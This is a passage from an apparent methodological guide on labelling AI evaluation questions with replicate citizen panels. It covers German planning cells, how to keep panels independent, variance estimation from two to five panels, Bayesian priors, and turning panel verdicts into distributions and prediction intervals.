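The formula also assumes that the correlation stays the same when the panel size changes, which is doubtful. In a ninety-minute discussion, nine people can each speak for ten minutes, but thirty people can each speak for only three. In the larger panel, a few confident members may do most of the talking, which could raise the correlation above the estimate that made a large panel look attractive. An estimate from panels of nine is good evidence about other panels of nine, but an evaluator who wants panels of 25 should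 pilot that size.

### Keeping replicate panels independent

Every formula above divides by the number of panels, which is correct only if the panels are independent. German planning cells, which Peter Dienel of the University of Wuppertal developed in the 1970s, are a useful precedent for running many panels on one programme. Organisers still use them, and *Planning cells in technology research and development* (2024) describes their use in designing a hospital screening system.

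A planning cell consists of about 25 randomly selected residents who usually work on a policy problem for four days. *Die Planungszelle* (Dienel, 2002) reports that every project gives several cells the same task and information. Organisers hold as many cells as possible to make the recommendations more reliable, and 14, 18 and even 24 cells have worked through one programme. English organisers who adopted the method held only one cell per project. Dienel suspects that the English name, "citizens jury", misled them, since a court has only one jury.

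*Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) describes a Bavarian project on consumer protection with 18 cells and 425 participants in five towns. Every cell followed the same 16 units, so in the terms used here the design was crossed. *Strategische Beteiligung an der Stadtteilentwicklung* (Schröder, 2014) describes a project in which three Berlin neighbourhoods each held two cells of 17 to 25 people on that neighbourhood's development, which is closer to a nested design.

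In both projects, the differences between some cells include differences between places. An evaluator can avoid this by recruiting everyone first and then assigning people to panels at random. Recruiting one panel at a time creates a similar problem, because people who sign up in different months may differ, and news between sessions can change opinions.

Planning cells limit the influence of their facilitators, called stewards, in two ways. First, each cell has two stewards, and Hendriks notes that a large project may use up to 40 stewards in total. Dienel welcomes the variety because it reduces the effect of any one steward's bias. Second, the stewards stay out of the groups of five where most discussion takes place. newDemocracy's *Planning Cells with Hans-Liudger Dienel* says the designers wanted a process immune to "bad" facilitators. A forceful member could still dominate an unmoderated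 group, so organisers reshuffle the groups several times a day.

Reshuffling could also help a crossed evaluation, for example by forming the 30 members of three panels into new panels of ten for each question and changing the facilitators as well. If the panel effect comes from the particular combination of people and facilitator, it would then be drawn anew for each question. Allowing for lasting strictness, the standard error over 20 questions would fall from 0.23 to 0.15. But people carry arguments from one panel to the next, so the panels would be isolated from each other only for the first question.

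Planning cells also lack full independence because, to save money, organisers usually run two of them an hour apart in the same building with the same presenters. A persuasive presenter can then move both cells in the same direction. If half the between-panel variance came from presenters, 18 large cells in nine such pairs would give only as much precision as 12 independent ones. Evaluators who cannot avoid pairing should treat each pair as one unit. They should also ask members not to discuss the questions outside their panel, and debrief facilitators only after the last panel has finished.

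Recorded presentations are one way to keep the materials the same for every panel. IDPF's *Planning Cell*, from the Wuppertal institute that continues Dienel's work, lists video recordings of the speakers among its additions to the method. Answers to members' questions should also be the same for every panel. For example, the briefing on the bills question does not specify whether the assistant has already warned the man. If one facilitator says that it has and another says that it hasn't, their panels are judging different cases. Facilitators should have a written list of permitted answers and say "the briefing doesn't specify" to everything else. In a crossed design, each panel should also judge the questions in a different random order, so that tiredness does not always affect the same ones.

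The best panel size depends heavily on the costs of the format, as planning cells show. Hendriks estimates $180,000–240,000 for eight cells with about 200 people, or roughly $26,000 per cell. Participants in the Bavarian project received about $165 each. If that payment were the only cost that grew with the number of members, and the member correlation were 0.2, the cheapest size would be about 23, close to the 25 that organisers use. Doubling the cost per member to cover meals, travel and recruitment reduces it to 15. Costs shared across the project, such as writing the programme, would lower it further because they do not increase with each new cell.

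At the end of a planning cell, participants individually award points to all the recommendations, according to FES's *Planungszelle und Bürger_innengutachten* (2018), a practice guide from a German political foundation. The organisers then combine the results of all the cells into one citizens' report. An evaluator who borrows the format should keep each cell's points separate, because between-panel variance is estimated from the differences between cells.

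## Estimating between-panel variance from two to five panels

Once an evaluator has held replicate panels, the standard deviation of their verdicts can replace the planning value. Suppose three panels of ten answer the bills question, and their members' private answers average 6.5, 5.4 and 7.0. The average verdict is 6.3 and the standard deviation of the verdicts is 0.82. Three panels could easily produce this standard deviation when the true value is 0.5 or 3, so the result is only weak support for the planning value of 0.8.

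### How wide the interval is

Let *s* be the standard deviation of *K* observed verdicts on one question and σ the true between-panel standard deviation. If verdicts are normally distributed, (*K* − 1)*s*²/σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. With three panels, the probability that it falls below *x* is 1 − e^(−*x*/2).

1. Setting that probability to 0.025 gives *x* = −2 ln 0.975 = 0.0506.
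2. Setting it to 0.975 gives *x* = −2 ln 0.025 = 7.38.
3. In 95% of repetitions, 2*s*²/σ² therefore lies between 0.0506 and 7.38.
4. Solving for σ gives a range from *s*√(2/7.38) = 0.52*s* to *s*√(2/0.0506) = 6.3*s*.

The same steps with other chi-squared distributions give the remaining rows.

| Panels | Lower limit for σ | Upper limit for σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × *s* | 32 × *s* |
| 3 | 0.52 × *s* | 6.3 × *s* |
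| 4 | 0.57 × *s* | 3.7 × *s* |
| 5 | 0.60 × *s* | 2.9 × *s* |
| 10 | 0.69 × *s* | 1.8 × *s* |

The upper limits are much further from the estimate than the lower ones because a few panels can easily have similar results by chance, even when the true variance is large, while panels that hardly vary rarely produce widely spread results. Going from two panels to three cuts the upper limit by a factor of five, the largest reduction from adding one panel in the table.

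For the three panels on the bills question, the interval runs from 0.43 to 5.1. The upper limit is impossible because, as Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020) point out in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter in Bayesian random-effects*, a bounded scale limits the standard deviation. On a 0–10 scale it cannot exceed 5, the value when half the panels answer 0 and half answer 10. Panels spread evenly over the whole scale would have a standard deviation of only 2.9. An evaluator can therefore rule out some values in this interval from the scale alone, before holding any panels.

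Medical statisticians know this problem well from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, and much of the advice below comes from that field. A study corresponds to a panel, and the study's sampling error corresponds to the noise from having only ten members. *Likelihood-based meta-analysis with few studies* (Seide and colleagues, 2018) examined 40 meta-analyses by a German health-technology institute and found that most combined only two studies.

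### Two panels

With two panels, the standard error of the average verdict is half the difference between the two verdicts. The standard deviation of two verdicts is their difference divided by √2, and dividing by √2 again gives the standard error of their average. Brennan (2002) proves this in *Estimated Standard Error of a Mean When There are only two Observations*, a technical note he first wrote for projects setting achievement levels on American school tests. In those projects, the two observations were the averages of two groups of raters who had worked independently, much like two panels.

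If the first two panels on the bills question had been the only ones, their verdicts of 6.5 and 5.4 would give an average of 5.95 and a standard error of 0.55. One standard error either side of the average runs exactly from one verdict to the other. For normally distributed verdicts, this range is a 50% confidence interval, not the 68% interval Brennan claims. Each verdict is equally likely to fall above or below the median of all possible verdicts, which for a normal distribution is also the mean, so the chance that the two verdicts fall on opposite sides of the mean is one half.

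An interval of one standard error each way has 68% coverage only if the standard error is known. With two panels, the standard error is estimated from the same two results as the mean, so when those results happen to be close together, the interval is both short and likely to miss the true mean. The correct multipliers come from the t distribution with one degree of freedom. A 68% interval needs 1.84 standard errors each way, and a 95% interval needs 12.7. Using 1.96 gives only 70% coverage.

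The 95% interval for the two verdicts extends 12.7 × 0.55 = 7.0 points either side of 5.95, from about −1 to 13, which covers the entire answer scale. The interval is correct if the evaluator has no other information, but it is useless as a description of the label.

### Estimates of zero

The standard deviation of the verdicts is zero only if the panels agree exactly. But many analyses try to isolate the variance that panels add beyond the chance selection of their members (σ²_P + σ²_QP in the variance model) by subtracting the members' contribution. The result, like the member correlation, can be negative, in which case software usually reports it as zero.

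Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*, give the formula for two studies. In terms of panels, the estimate is

[(difference between the verdicts)² − (sum of their squared standard errors)] / 2

With ten members per panel and a member variance of 1.6, variation among members alone gives each verdict a squared standard error of 0.16. Verdicts of 6.5 and 5.4 from two panels give a between-panel variance estimate of (1.21 − 0.32)/2 = 0.45, close to the true value of 0.4 assumed in this example. Verdicts of 6.5 and 6.0 give (0.25 − 0.32)/2 = −0.04, which is set to zero because a variance can't be negative. The estimate is also set to zero for any other two verdicts less than 0.57 points apart.

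Changing the estimator does not prevent estimates of zero. With two panels, the usual moment and likelihood estimators all give the same answer. A likelihood method picks the variance that makes the data most probable, which is zero when the verdicts differ by less than member noise alone would predict. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, notes that data can never rule out a group-level variance of zero and that any unbiased estimator of this variance must allow negative values.

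The table shows how often the estimate is zero for panels of ten, assuming normal verdicts and a known member variance of 1.6.

| True variance added by panels | 2 panels | 3 panels | 5 panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68% | 63% | 59% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 46% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 41% | 25% | 11% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 13% | 3% |

With two panels, an estimate of zero is less than twice as likely when panels add nothing as when they add the 0.4 assumed for the bills question, so it is very weak evidence that panels agree. If the correlation were 0.02, the small value in the health deliberation trial, two panels of twelve would give an estimate of zero about 63% of the time, so that result would hardly help distinguish a correlation of 0.02 from none.

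Variance estimates of zero also occur with real studies. Friede and colleagues analysed five pairs of trials in rare diseases and estimated the between-trial variance as zero for four of them. One pair had odds ratios (a measure of treatment effect) of 0.27 and 0.13, a twofold difference. A companion paper, *Meta-analysis of few small studies in orphan diseases* (Friede, Röver and colleagues, 2016), simulated sets of three trials with substantial true differences between them. Three standard estimators returned zero in 45% to 52% of the sets.

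It is therefore a mistake to report a between-panel variance estimate of zero as "the panels agreed", and using that zero to compute a standard error does more damage. For two panels of ten, the standard error of the average verdict should be √(0.56/2) = 0.53. Setting the between-panel variance to zero reduces it to √(1.6/20) = 0.28, which treats the members as twenty independent people. An evaluator could fit the right model, with the panel as the unit of analysis, and still get the interval that the model was supposed to replace. The remedy is to report the upper limit for the variance alongside the zero, or to use a method that averages over the variance's possible values.

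Chung, Rabe-Hesketh and colleagues (2013), in *A Nondegenerate Penalized Likelihood Estimator for Variance Parameters in Multilevel Models*, offer a partial remedy for people who use likelihood software by adding a mild penalty that keeps the estimate positive. When the ordinary estimate would be zero, the penalized estimate is about one standard error above zero. This avoids the worst results, but an analyst who treats that single value as known still ignores most of the uncertainty.

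### Adding outside information with a prior

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that σ could plausibly have, and combines it with the verdicts to give a posterior distribution. The choice of prior hardly matters when there are many panels, but with two to five, excluding absurd values such as a standard deviation of 5 depends heavily on the prior.

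A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal curve centred on zero. The analyst sets its one parameter, the scale, to reflect how large a variance seems plausible. Half the probability lies below 0.67 times the scale, and 95% lies below 1.96 times the scale. Röver and colleagues suggest checking a scale by looking at the differences between panels that it implies. For a given σ, the median gap between two randomly chosen panels is 0.95σ, so an evaluator can ask whether a typical gap of one point, or of three, is believable.

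For the bills question, a scale of 1 is a reasonable starting point. It gives an average σ of 0.8, the planning value for private answers after a facilitated discussion, and a 5% chance that σ is above about 2, the cautious value from the mock juries. The table shows results for the verdicts 6.5, 5.4 and 7.0 under this prior and two alternatives. The prior applies to the standard deviation of the verdicts themselves, and the analysis makes no assumption about their average.

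| Prior for σ | Central estimate of σ | 95% interval for σ | 95% interval for the average verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.43–5.1 | 4.3–8.3 |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.39–1.3 | 5.4–7.2 |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 0.90 | 0.44–2.0 | 5.0–7.6 |
| Half-normal, scale 2 | 1.13 | 0.47–3.3 | 4.5–8.1 |

The lower limits for σ barely depend on the prior, because the three verdicts are evidence against a very small σ, but the upper limits come almost entirely from the prior. Before seeing any verdicts, an analyst with a prior scale of 1 would have put the upper limit at 2.2, and the three verdicts lower it only to 2.0. Röver and colleagues also found that the posterior closely resembled the prior in several of their medical examples. They conclude that an analyst has to be willing to stand by the prior in such cases.

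The choice of scale can also change the conclusion. Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that panels of this kind lean, on average, towards alerting the daughter, which means an average above 5. With a scale of 0.5, the interval supports the claim. With a scale of 1, its lower limit is almost exactly 5, and with a scale of 2, the interval no longer supports the claim. The evaluator should report that the verdicts lean that way but that the result depends on how much panels are expected to differ.

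Gelman and Röver's group disagree somewhat about when to settle on a prior. Gelman regards any weakly informative prior as provisional: if the posterior looks unreasonable, the analyst has left out some knowledge and should add it. Röver and colleagues favour specifying the prior in advance, partly to avoid suspicion that someone adjusted it afterwards, and they warn against trying many alternatives. For a model evaluation, fixing the prior in advance seems safer, because the evaluator often has an interest in how the model scores. Repeating the analysis with increasing scales of the same distribution is a convenient check, since a prior that favours larger variances always gives a posterior that does too.

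The shape of the prior matters mainly when the data contradict it. If the three panels had returned 2, 5 and 9, the sample standard deviation would be 3.5, but a half-normal prior with a scale of 1 would pull the central estimate down to 2.1. A half-t prior has a longer tail, so it pulls the estimate down less when panels disagree that much. In 2006 Gelman recommended its most extreme version, the half-Cauchy, for small numbers of groups. He tested it on the effects of test coaching in three schools, where a flat prior had left implausibly large values in the posterior. With one or two groups, a flat prior fails because the posterior has infinite mass at large values.

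On a bounded rating scale, though, the half-Cauchy's tail is too long. A half-Cauchy with the same median as a half-normal with a scale of 1 puts more than 8% of its probability on standard deviations above 5, which cannot occur. A half-t with four degrees of freedom is a better compromise. Gelman's own preference has changed. In a 2018 blog post, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, he favours a half-normal with a scale of 1. That scale suits his usual units of measurement and isn't a universal default. For ratings from 0 to 100, the equivalent of the prior used here would have a scale of 10.

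The older practice of giving the variance an inverse-gamma prior with very small parameters is best avoided. Some software examples use this prior because it is meant to be uninformative, but Gelman shows that it has a sharp peak near zero and can dominate the result when there are few groups.

### Pooling variance across questions

Three panels on one question give a variance estimate with two degrees of freedom, but most evaluations have several questions. If panels differ by similar amounts on every question, the evaluator can average the variances from the separate questions and add up their degrees of freedom.

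*The effect of sample size and bias on the reliability of estimates* describes a formula that Dahlberg published in 1940 for repeated measurements, which can estimate the between-panel standard deviation from two panels per question. The formula adds up the squared differences between paired measurements, divides by twice the number of pairs and takes the square root. If pairs of panels differ by 1.1, 0.3, 1.6 and 0.4 points on four questions, the squares add up to 4.02 and the estimate is √(4.02/8) = 0.71 points. If each question had its own two panels, this estimate has four degrees of freedom, as many as five panels on a single question would provide.

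In a nested design with 40 questions and three panels for each, the pooled estimate has 40 × 2 = 80 degrees of freedom. The 95% interval for σ then runs from 0.87 to 1.18 times the estimate, compared with 0.52 to 6.3 times for a single question with three panels.

If the same three panels judge all 40 questions, there are still 120 verdicts, but the panel effect has only two degrees of freedom. The question-by-panel effect, together with member noise, has 2 × 39 = 78.

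With the invented variances and ten members per panel, the residual mean square should be about 0.3 + 0.16 = 0.46, and the mean square between panels about 0.46 + 40 × 0.1 = 4.46. If the data gave these values, the estimated panel variance would be (4.46 − 0.46)/40 = 0.1, which matches the invented value. But with two degrees of freedom, the true value of the mean square between panels could be anywhere from 1.2 to 176, so the standard deviation of the panel effect could be as low as 0.14 or as high as 2.1.

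This uncertainty carries over to the average verdict across the 40 questions.

| Design | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | Half-width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 panels, three per question | √(0.56/120) = 0.07 | 80 | 0.14 |
| Three panels, all questions | √(4.46/120) = 0.19 | 2 | 0.83 |

The crossed design has a standard error nearly three times as large, and its t multiplier is more than twice as large. An analyst could easily overlook this and assign 80 degrees of freedom to the average of the 40 within-question variances, which is about 0.56 in a crossed design too. The part of that average that comes from the panel effect repeats the same three panels' differences 40 times, so 80 is too many.

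Dividing the questions into blocks eases this problem too. With 12 panels, three for each of four blocks of ten questions, the panel effect has 4 × 2 = 8 degrees of freedom. Alternatively, an evaluator with only three crossed panels can put a prior on the panel effect and estimate everything else from the data.

### Shrinking each question's variance towards a common value

Pooling assumes that σ is the same for every question, which is doubtful when some questions are contested and others obvious. If half the questions were obvious, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and half were contested, with a standard deviation of 1.0, the pooled value would be 0.76. Intervals for the obvious questions would be about twice as wide as they should be, and intervals for the contested ones would be too narrow.

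The variances of the individual questions are a poor guide to whether this is happening. With three panels per question and the same σ for every question, the largest of 40 sample variances would average 4.3 times the true variance, and the smallest would average one fortieth of it. For a true variance of 0.56, those averages are 2.4 and 0.014. A rough check is to compare the standard deviation of the 40 sample variances with their mean. The two should be about equal if chance alone explains the differences. A standard deviation well above the mean suggests that some questions really divide panels more than others.

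If so, the evaluator can take a middle course and move each question's variance part of the way towards a common value. For a question with *d* degrees of freedom and a sample variance *s*², the adjusted variance is

(*d*₀*s*₀² + *d* *s*²) / (*d*₀ + *d*)

Here *s*₀² is the common value, and *d*₀ is its weight in degrees of freedom. The evaluator estimates both from all the questions. When the sample variances vary about as much as expected by chance, *d*₀ is very large and the formula amounts to pooling. The more they vary beyond that, the smaller *d*₀ becomes, and the more each question's estimate depends on its own panels.

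Suppose a nested evaluation with three panels per question gives *s*₀² = 0.5 and *d*₀ = 6. Two of its questions might look like this:

| Verdicts | Standard deviation, alone | Half-width of 95% interval, alone | Standard deviation, adjusted | Half-width, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 5.5, 7.0 | 1.50 | 3.7 | 0.97 | 1.3 |
| 6.4, 6.5, 6.6 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.8 |

The adjustment shortens the first interval and lengthens the second. The second correction is more important because, in a set of 40 questions, chance alone will often produce three verdicts within 0.2 points of each other. An evaluator might mistake this agreement for a very reliable label and give the question extra weight in the model's score. The adjusted intervals also use eight degrees of freedom instead of two, which lowers the t multiplier from 4.3 to 2.3.

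Gelman applies a fuller version to an experiment with nine sources of variation, most of them with four degrees of freedom or fewer. He gives the nine standard deviations a common half-Cauchy distribution and estimates its scale from the data. Compared with an analysis using flat priors, most of the central estimates hardly change, but the upper limits fall sharply. For panels, this approach needs a fair number of questions, because a handful is too few to estimate how much σ varies between them. An evaluator who expects certain questions to be contested should shrink the σ estimates for those questions towards a separate common value, and should group the questions before seeing any verdicts.

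### Intervals for the average verdict

For one question with panels of equal size, the t interval with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom is exact if verdicts are normally distributed and the panels are independent. Using 1.96 standard errors instead makes the interval too short. Many statistical packages offer cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for any correlation within a group. The basic version divides by *K* instead of *K* − 1, which makes the interval even shorter. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals would contain the true average.

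| Panels | 1.96 basic robust standard errors | 1.96 ordinary standard errors | Multiplier needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 70% | 12.7 |
| 3 | 75% | 81% | 4.3 |
| 5 | 85% | 88% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 92% | 2.3 |

Robust standard errors are reliable only with many groups. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, warn that the standard tests can reject true hypotheses too often with five to thirty groups. Bias-reduced versions correct the standard error and estimate suitable degrees of freedom. For a simple average over panels of equal size, they give exactly the t interval, so they help only when panels differ in size or the analysis includes other variables.

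The Kenward-Roger correction makes a similar adjustment for models with random panel effects. It enlarges the standard error to account for the variances being estimated, and it calculates approximate degrees of freedom. With equal panels and a positive estimate of the panel variance, it too reproduces the t interval. When the estimate is zero, however, some software drops the panel effect and bases the degrees of freedom on the number of members instead of the number of panels. An evaluator should therefore check the reported degrees of freedom. For three panels of ten, the correct number is two, and a figure near 29 means that the correction has failed.

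Even an exact t interval can be misleading in a particular case. In one of Friede and colleagues' pairs of trials, the two results were so close that a t-based method gave a standard error of 0.089, although the trials' own sampling error implied 0.765. Similarly, if two panels of ten gave 6.4 and 6.5, the standard error would be 0.05, far below the 0.28 that member noise alone would produce. The t interval would still have a reasonable width, from 5.8 to 7.1, because the standard error is multiplied by 12.7. The 95% coverage is an average over repetitions in which most intervals are far too wide and a few are too narrow.

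A modified method avoids this by never using a standard error smaller than the one calculated from the studies' sampling errors and the estimated variance between them, but it gives longer confidence intervals. Friede and colleagues compared it with the alternatives in a simulation of three trials.

| Method | Share of 95% intervals containing the true average | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Normal multiplier of 1.96 | 91.7% | 2.51 |
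| Modified t method | 99.9% | 5.58 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 1 | 98.0% | 3.00 |
| Bayesian, half-normal prior with scale 0.5 | 94.2% | 2.38 |

The normal multiplier does better here than the 81% calculated above for three panels, because most of the variation in these trials came from sampling error of known size. Panels resemble these trials only if members account for most of the variance in the verdicts. The good results for the priors also depend on the true standard deviation, 0.75, being plausible under both. In the two-study simulations, the intervals from the narrower prior missed much more often when the true standard deviation was larger than the prior allowed for. Seide and colleagues found that all the non-Bayesian methods they tested fell short of 95% when there were few studies with real differences between them, especially when the studies were of unequal size.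 Adjusting with the t distribution generally helped.

Unlike medical reviewers, evaluators can choose the size of their panels, and small differences in size do little harm. With the invented variances, the variance of a verdict is 0.53 for a panel of 12 and 0.60 for a panel of 8, so an unweighted average and an ordinary t interval remain adequate if a few members are absent.

*Generalized inferential models for meta-analyses based on few studies* (2019) removes the between-study variance from the calculation, which avoids having to estimate it accurately. This may give better intervals for the average, but an evaluator who wants to know how far the next panel could differ still needs to estimate the variance.

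The wild cluster bootstrap, which Cameron and colleagues proposed for small numbers of groups, tests a hypothetical value of the average by simulation. For a single question, it works as follows:

1. Subtract the hypothetical average from each panel's verdict.
2. Keep or reverse the sign of each panel's difference at random, and recalculate the t statistic.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the simulated statistic is at least as extreme as the real one.

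A 95% interval consists of all the hypothetical values that the test does not reject at the 5% level. Five panels allow only 2⁵ = 32 patterns of signs. Two of these, the real pattern and its mirror image, always give a statistic as extreme as the observed one, so the p-value cannot be lower than 2/32, or 0.063. The test therefore cannot reject any value at the 5% level, and the 95% interval is infinitely wide. Rejection at that level requires at least six panels, for which the lowest possible p-value is 0.031. Some versions of the test draw from six possible weights instead of two signs, which allows smaller p-values but adds no information about the panels.

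For the five panels that voted on the bills question, the bootstrap gives a p-value of 0.50 for the hypothesis that the average yes share is 50%, and the t test gives 0.44. The two methods agree here because the evidence is so weak. (Yes/no decisions by whole panels need a different calculation, since five identical decisions have no spread to resample.)

Econometricians later found in simulations that the bootstrap can also fail with more groups, when only a few of them receive the treatment. Suppose an evaluator holds 12 panels and gives a new briefing to two of them. The usual bootstrap, which resamples under the hypothesis of no effect, would almost never detect a difference, while the version that does not impose this hypothesis would find differences far too often. Giving the new briefing to six of the 12 panels avoids the problem without adding panels.

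## Turning several verdicts into a distribution

The three panels on the bills question gave 6.5, 5.4 and 7.0. An evaluator who keeps only their average, 6.3, will mark down a model that answers 5.5, although one panel gave 5.4. Keeping the verdicts as a distribution avoids this, but the evaluator has to be clear about what the distribution describes.

### Three distributions that are easy to confuse

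The table uses the invented variances from the bills question, with ten members per panel.

| Distribution | Standard deviation with 3 panels | With 30 panels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions of individuals after discussion | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Verdicts of possible panels | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The analyst's uncertainty about the average verdict | 0.43 | 0.14 |

Only the last of these shrinks as the evaluator holds more panels. The other two are properties of the people and the panels, so more data makes the estimates of them more precise but doesn't reduce them.

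Readers often mistake a precisely estimated average for consistent outcomes. Zhang, Heck and colleagues report in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the two. In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants who saw confidence intervals for an average overestimated a treatment's effect and were willing to pay more for it, compared with participants who saw intervals for individual outcomes. Similarly, readers of a benchmark labelled by deliberating panels could take a narrow interval around the average verdict as evidence that the panels agree.

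The distribution a model should match depends on the model's purpose. If the model should give one considered answer, the target is the centre of the verdict distribution. If it stands in for a panel or forecasts a panel's verdict, it should answer yes about as often as panels do. If it conveys the range of public opinion, it should match the distribution of individuals' answers. The analyst's uncertainty should be included in the error of the model's score rather than in the target, which would otherwise narrow as the evaluator ran more panels.

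The choice can change the target greatly. Suppose 65% of informed individuals favour alerting the daughter, and panels of 11 decide by majority. If members voted independently, 85% of panels would decide to alert her. If discussion made every panel unanimous without changing overall support, 65% would. We can't tell from individual opinions alone which figure is closer to how real panels would decide.

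*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a classifier that produces something close to a verdict distribution. It predicts how each annotator in a data set would label an online comment, repeatedly draws juries of a chosen composition from those annotators, and can show how many juries would have ruled differently. When 18 online moderators chose the composition, 14% of classifications changed. But the simulated jurors never talk to each other, so the spread between juries comes entirely from who sits on them.

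### Yes/no verdicts

Let *p* be the probability that a new panel would answer yes to a question. If *k* of *K* panels said yes, the raw estimate of *p* is *k*/*K*. With three panels, this estimate can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, and an estimate of 0% or 100% implies that every new panel would give the same answer.

A beta-binomial model gives more believable estimates. It assumes that the values of *p* for different questions follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, *a* and *b*. The probability that the next panel says yes is then

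(*k* + *a*) / (*K* + *a* + *b*)

The formula treats *a* and *b* as the numbers of imaginary panels that had already said yes and no. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, sets both to 1 when it converts the votes of three to six annotators per item into probabilities. For panels, that would be a strong assumption, because it treats every value of *p* as equally likely, which implies that two panels would disagree on a third of all questions. The hysterectomy panels disagreed less often, on about 23% of scenarios, and the coronary panels disagreed on about 5% when judging overuse.

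An evaluator with enough questions can estimate *a* and *b* from the verdicts. Suppose each of 40 questions has its own three panels. All three panels say no on 14 questions, one says yes on 6, two say yes on another 6, and all three say yes on the remaining 14.

1. Half of the 120 verdicts are yes, so two panels that ignored the question would disagree 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50% of the time.
2. Three panels form three pairs, and on each of the 12 split questions two of the pairs disagree. That makes 24 disagreeing pairs out of 120, or 20%.
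3. The ratio of the two rates is 0.20/0.50 = 0.4. In the model, this ratio equals (*a* + *b*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), so *a* + *b* = 0.4/0.6 = 0.67.
4. Because half of the verdicts are yes, *a* and *b* are equal, at 0.33 each.

In a more contested set of 40 questions, 8 might get no yes verdicts, 12 might get one, 12 might get two and 8 might get three. The same steps then give *a* = *b* = 2. The table shows the probability that a fourth panel says yes.

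| Yes verdicts from three panels | Raw frequency | Fixed prior, *a* = *b* = 1 | Learned, mostly clear questions | Learned, contested questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 91% | 71% |
| 2 | 67% | 60% | 64% | 57% |
| 1 | 33% | 40% | 36% | 43% |
| 0 | 0% | 20% | 9% | 29% |

Three yes verdicts are much stronger evidence in the first set than in the second, where three panels fairly often agree by chance. The evaluator should separate contested questions from clear ones before seeing any verdicts, as when pooling variances across questions.

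The method needs at least two panels on many of the questions. With one panel per question, we can estimate the overall share of yes verdicts but not *a* + *b*. The method also assumes that verdicts on different questions are independent. In a crossed design they aren't, so the model needs a panel effect as well.

For more than two options, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the beta. If *k*ⱼ panels choose option *j*, and *π*ⱼ is the share of verdicts that option would get on a typical question, the probability that the next panel chooses it is

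(*k*ⱼ + *απ*ⱼ) / (*K* + *α*)

The concentration *α* corresponds to *a* + *b*. *Leveraging Noisy Manual Labels as Useful Information* (2025) applies this model to counts of annotators' labels and describes its two limiting cases. As *α* approaches zero, each item has a single label that every annotator would choose, and as *α* grows without bound, all items share the same label probabilities.

Suppose five panels choose between alerting the daughter at once, warning the man first, and doing nothing, and they split 3, 2 and 0. If the options mean different things on different questions, they have no typical shares to estimate, so the evaluator can set each share to one third and estimate only *α*. If two panels disagree on 40% of questions, compared with the 67% expected from random choice, the ratio is 0.6 and *α* = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The probabilities of the three options are then 3.5/6.5, 2.5/6.5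 and 0.5/6.5, or 54%, 38% and 8%. The model ignores any order among the options, so it treats warning the man first as no closer to alerting the daughter than doing nothing is.

### What unanimity proves

The learned estimates rely mostly on data from the other questions. A few unanimous panels are weak evidence by themselves. If each new panel has a probability *d* of dissenting, the probability that *K* panels all agree is (1 − *d*)^*K*. The 95% upper limit for *d* is 1 − 0.05^(1/*K*), the value at which all *K* panels would agree only 5% of the time.

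| Panels, all in agreement | Upper limit for the chance of a dissenting verdict |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |

Three agreeing panels are not enough to rule out that most panels would decide the other way, and five are barely enough. With the prior learned from the mostly clear questions, the upper limit on the share of panels that would decide the other way falls from 63% to 39% after three agreeing panels. The lower limit is only as reliable as the assumption that this question resembles the other 39.

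### The next panel's score

For numerical verdicts, a prediction interval gives the range in which the next panel's verdict should fall. If *K* panels have an average verdict and a standard deviation *s*, the interval is

average ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*K*)

where *t* is the multiplier with *K* − 1 degrees of freedom. The 1 under the square root is the variation of the new panel, and the 1/*K* is the error in the average. A confidence interval for the average has only the second term, so the prediction interval is √(*K* + 1) times as wide.

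The three panels on the bills question gave a confidence interval from 4.3 to 8.3. With *t* = 4.30 and *s* = 0.82, the prediction interval extends 4.1 points either side of the mean of 6.3, from 2.2 to beyond the top of the scale. The ratio of the prediction interval's width to the confidence interval's width grows with the number of panels, as the half-widths for *s* = 0.8 show.

| Panels | Interval for the average | Interval for the next panel |
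|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.6 |

With 20 panels, an evaluator can estimate the average verdict to within half a point, but the next panel's verdict could still differ from that estimate by more than a point and a half.

A prior on the between-panel standard deviation narrows both intervals by the same factor. Under the half-normal prior with a scale of 1, the prediction interval for the bills question runs from 3.8 to 8.8.

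*Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues, 2025) recommends that medical reviewers also report the share of comparable studies in which a treatment would bring relevant benefit or harm. The same idea suits verdicts, because it often matters most whether the next panel falls above or below a threshold. For the bills question, the chance that the next panel averages below 5 is 15% without a prior and 12% with one.

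A 95% prediction interval contains the next verdict in 95% of repetitions of the whole study, with new first panels drawn each time. A particular interval may contain a smaller share of future verdicts. With three panels, about one interval in twelve would contain less than 80% of them, because the three verdicts happened to be close together or off-centre. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* recommends caution for this reason, even where the average coverage is correct.

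### Is disagreement between panels information or error?

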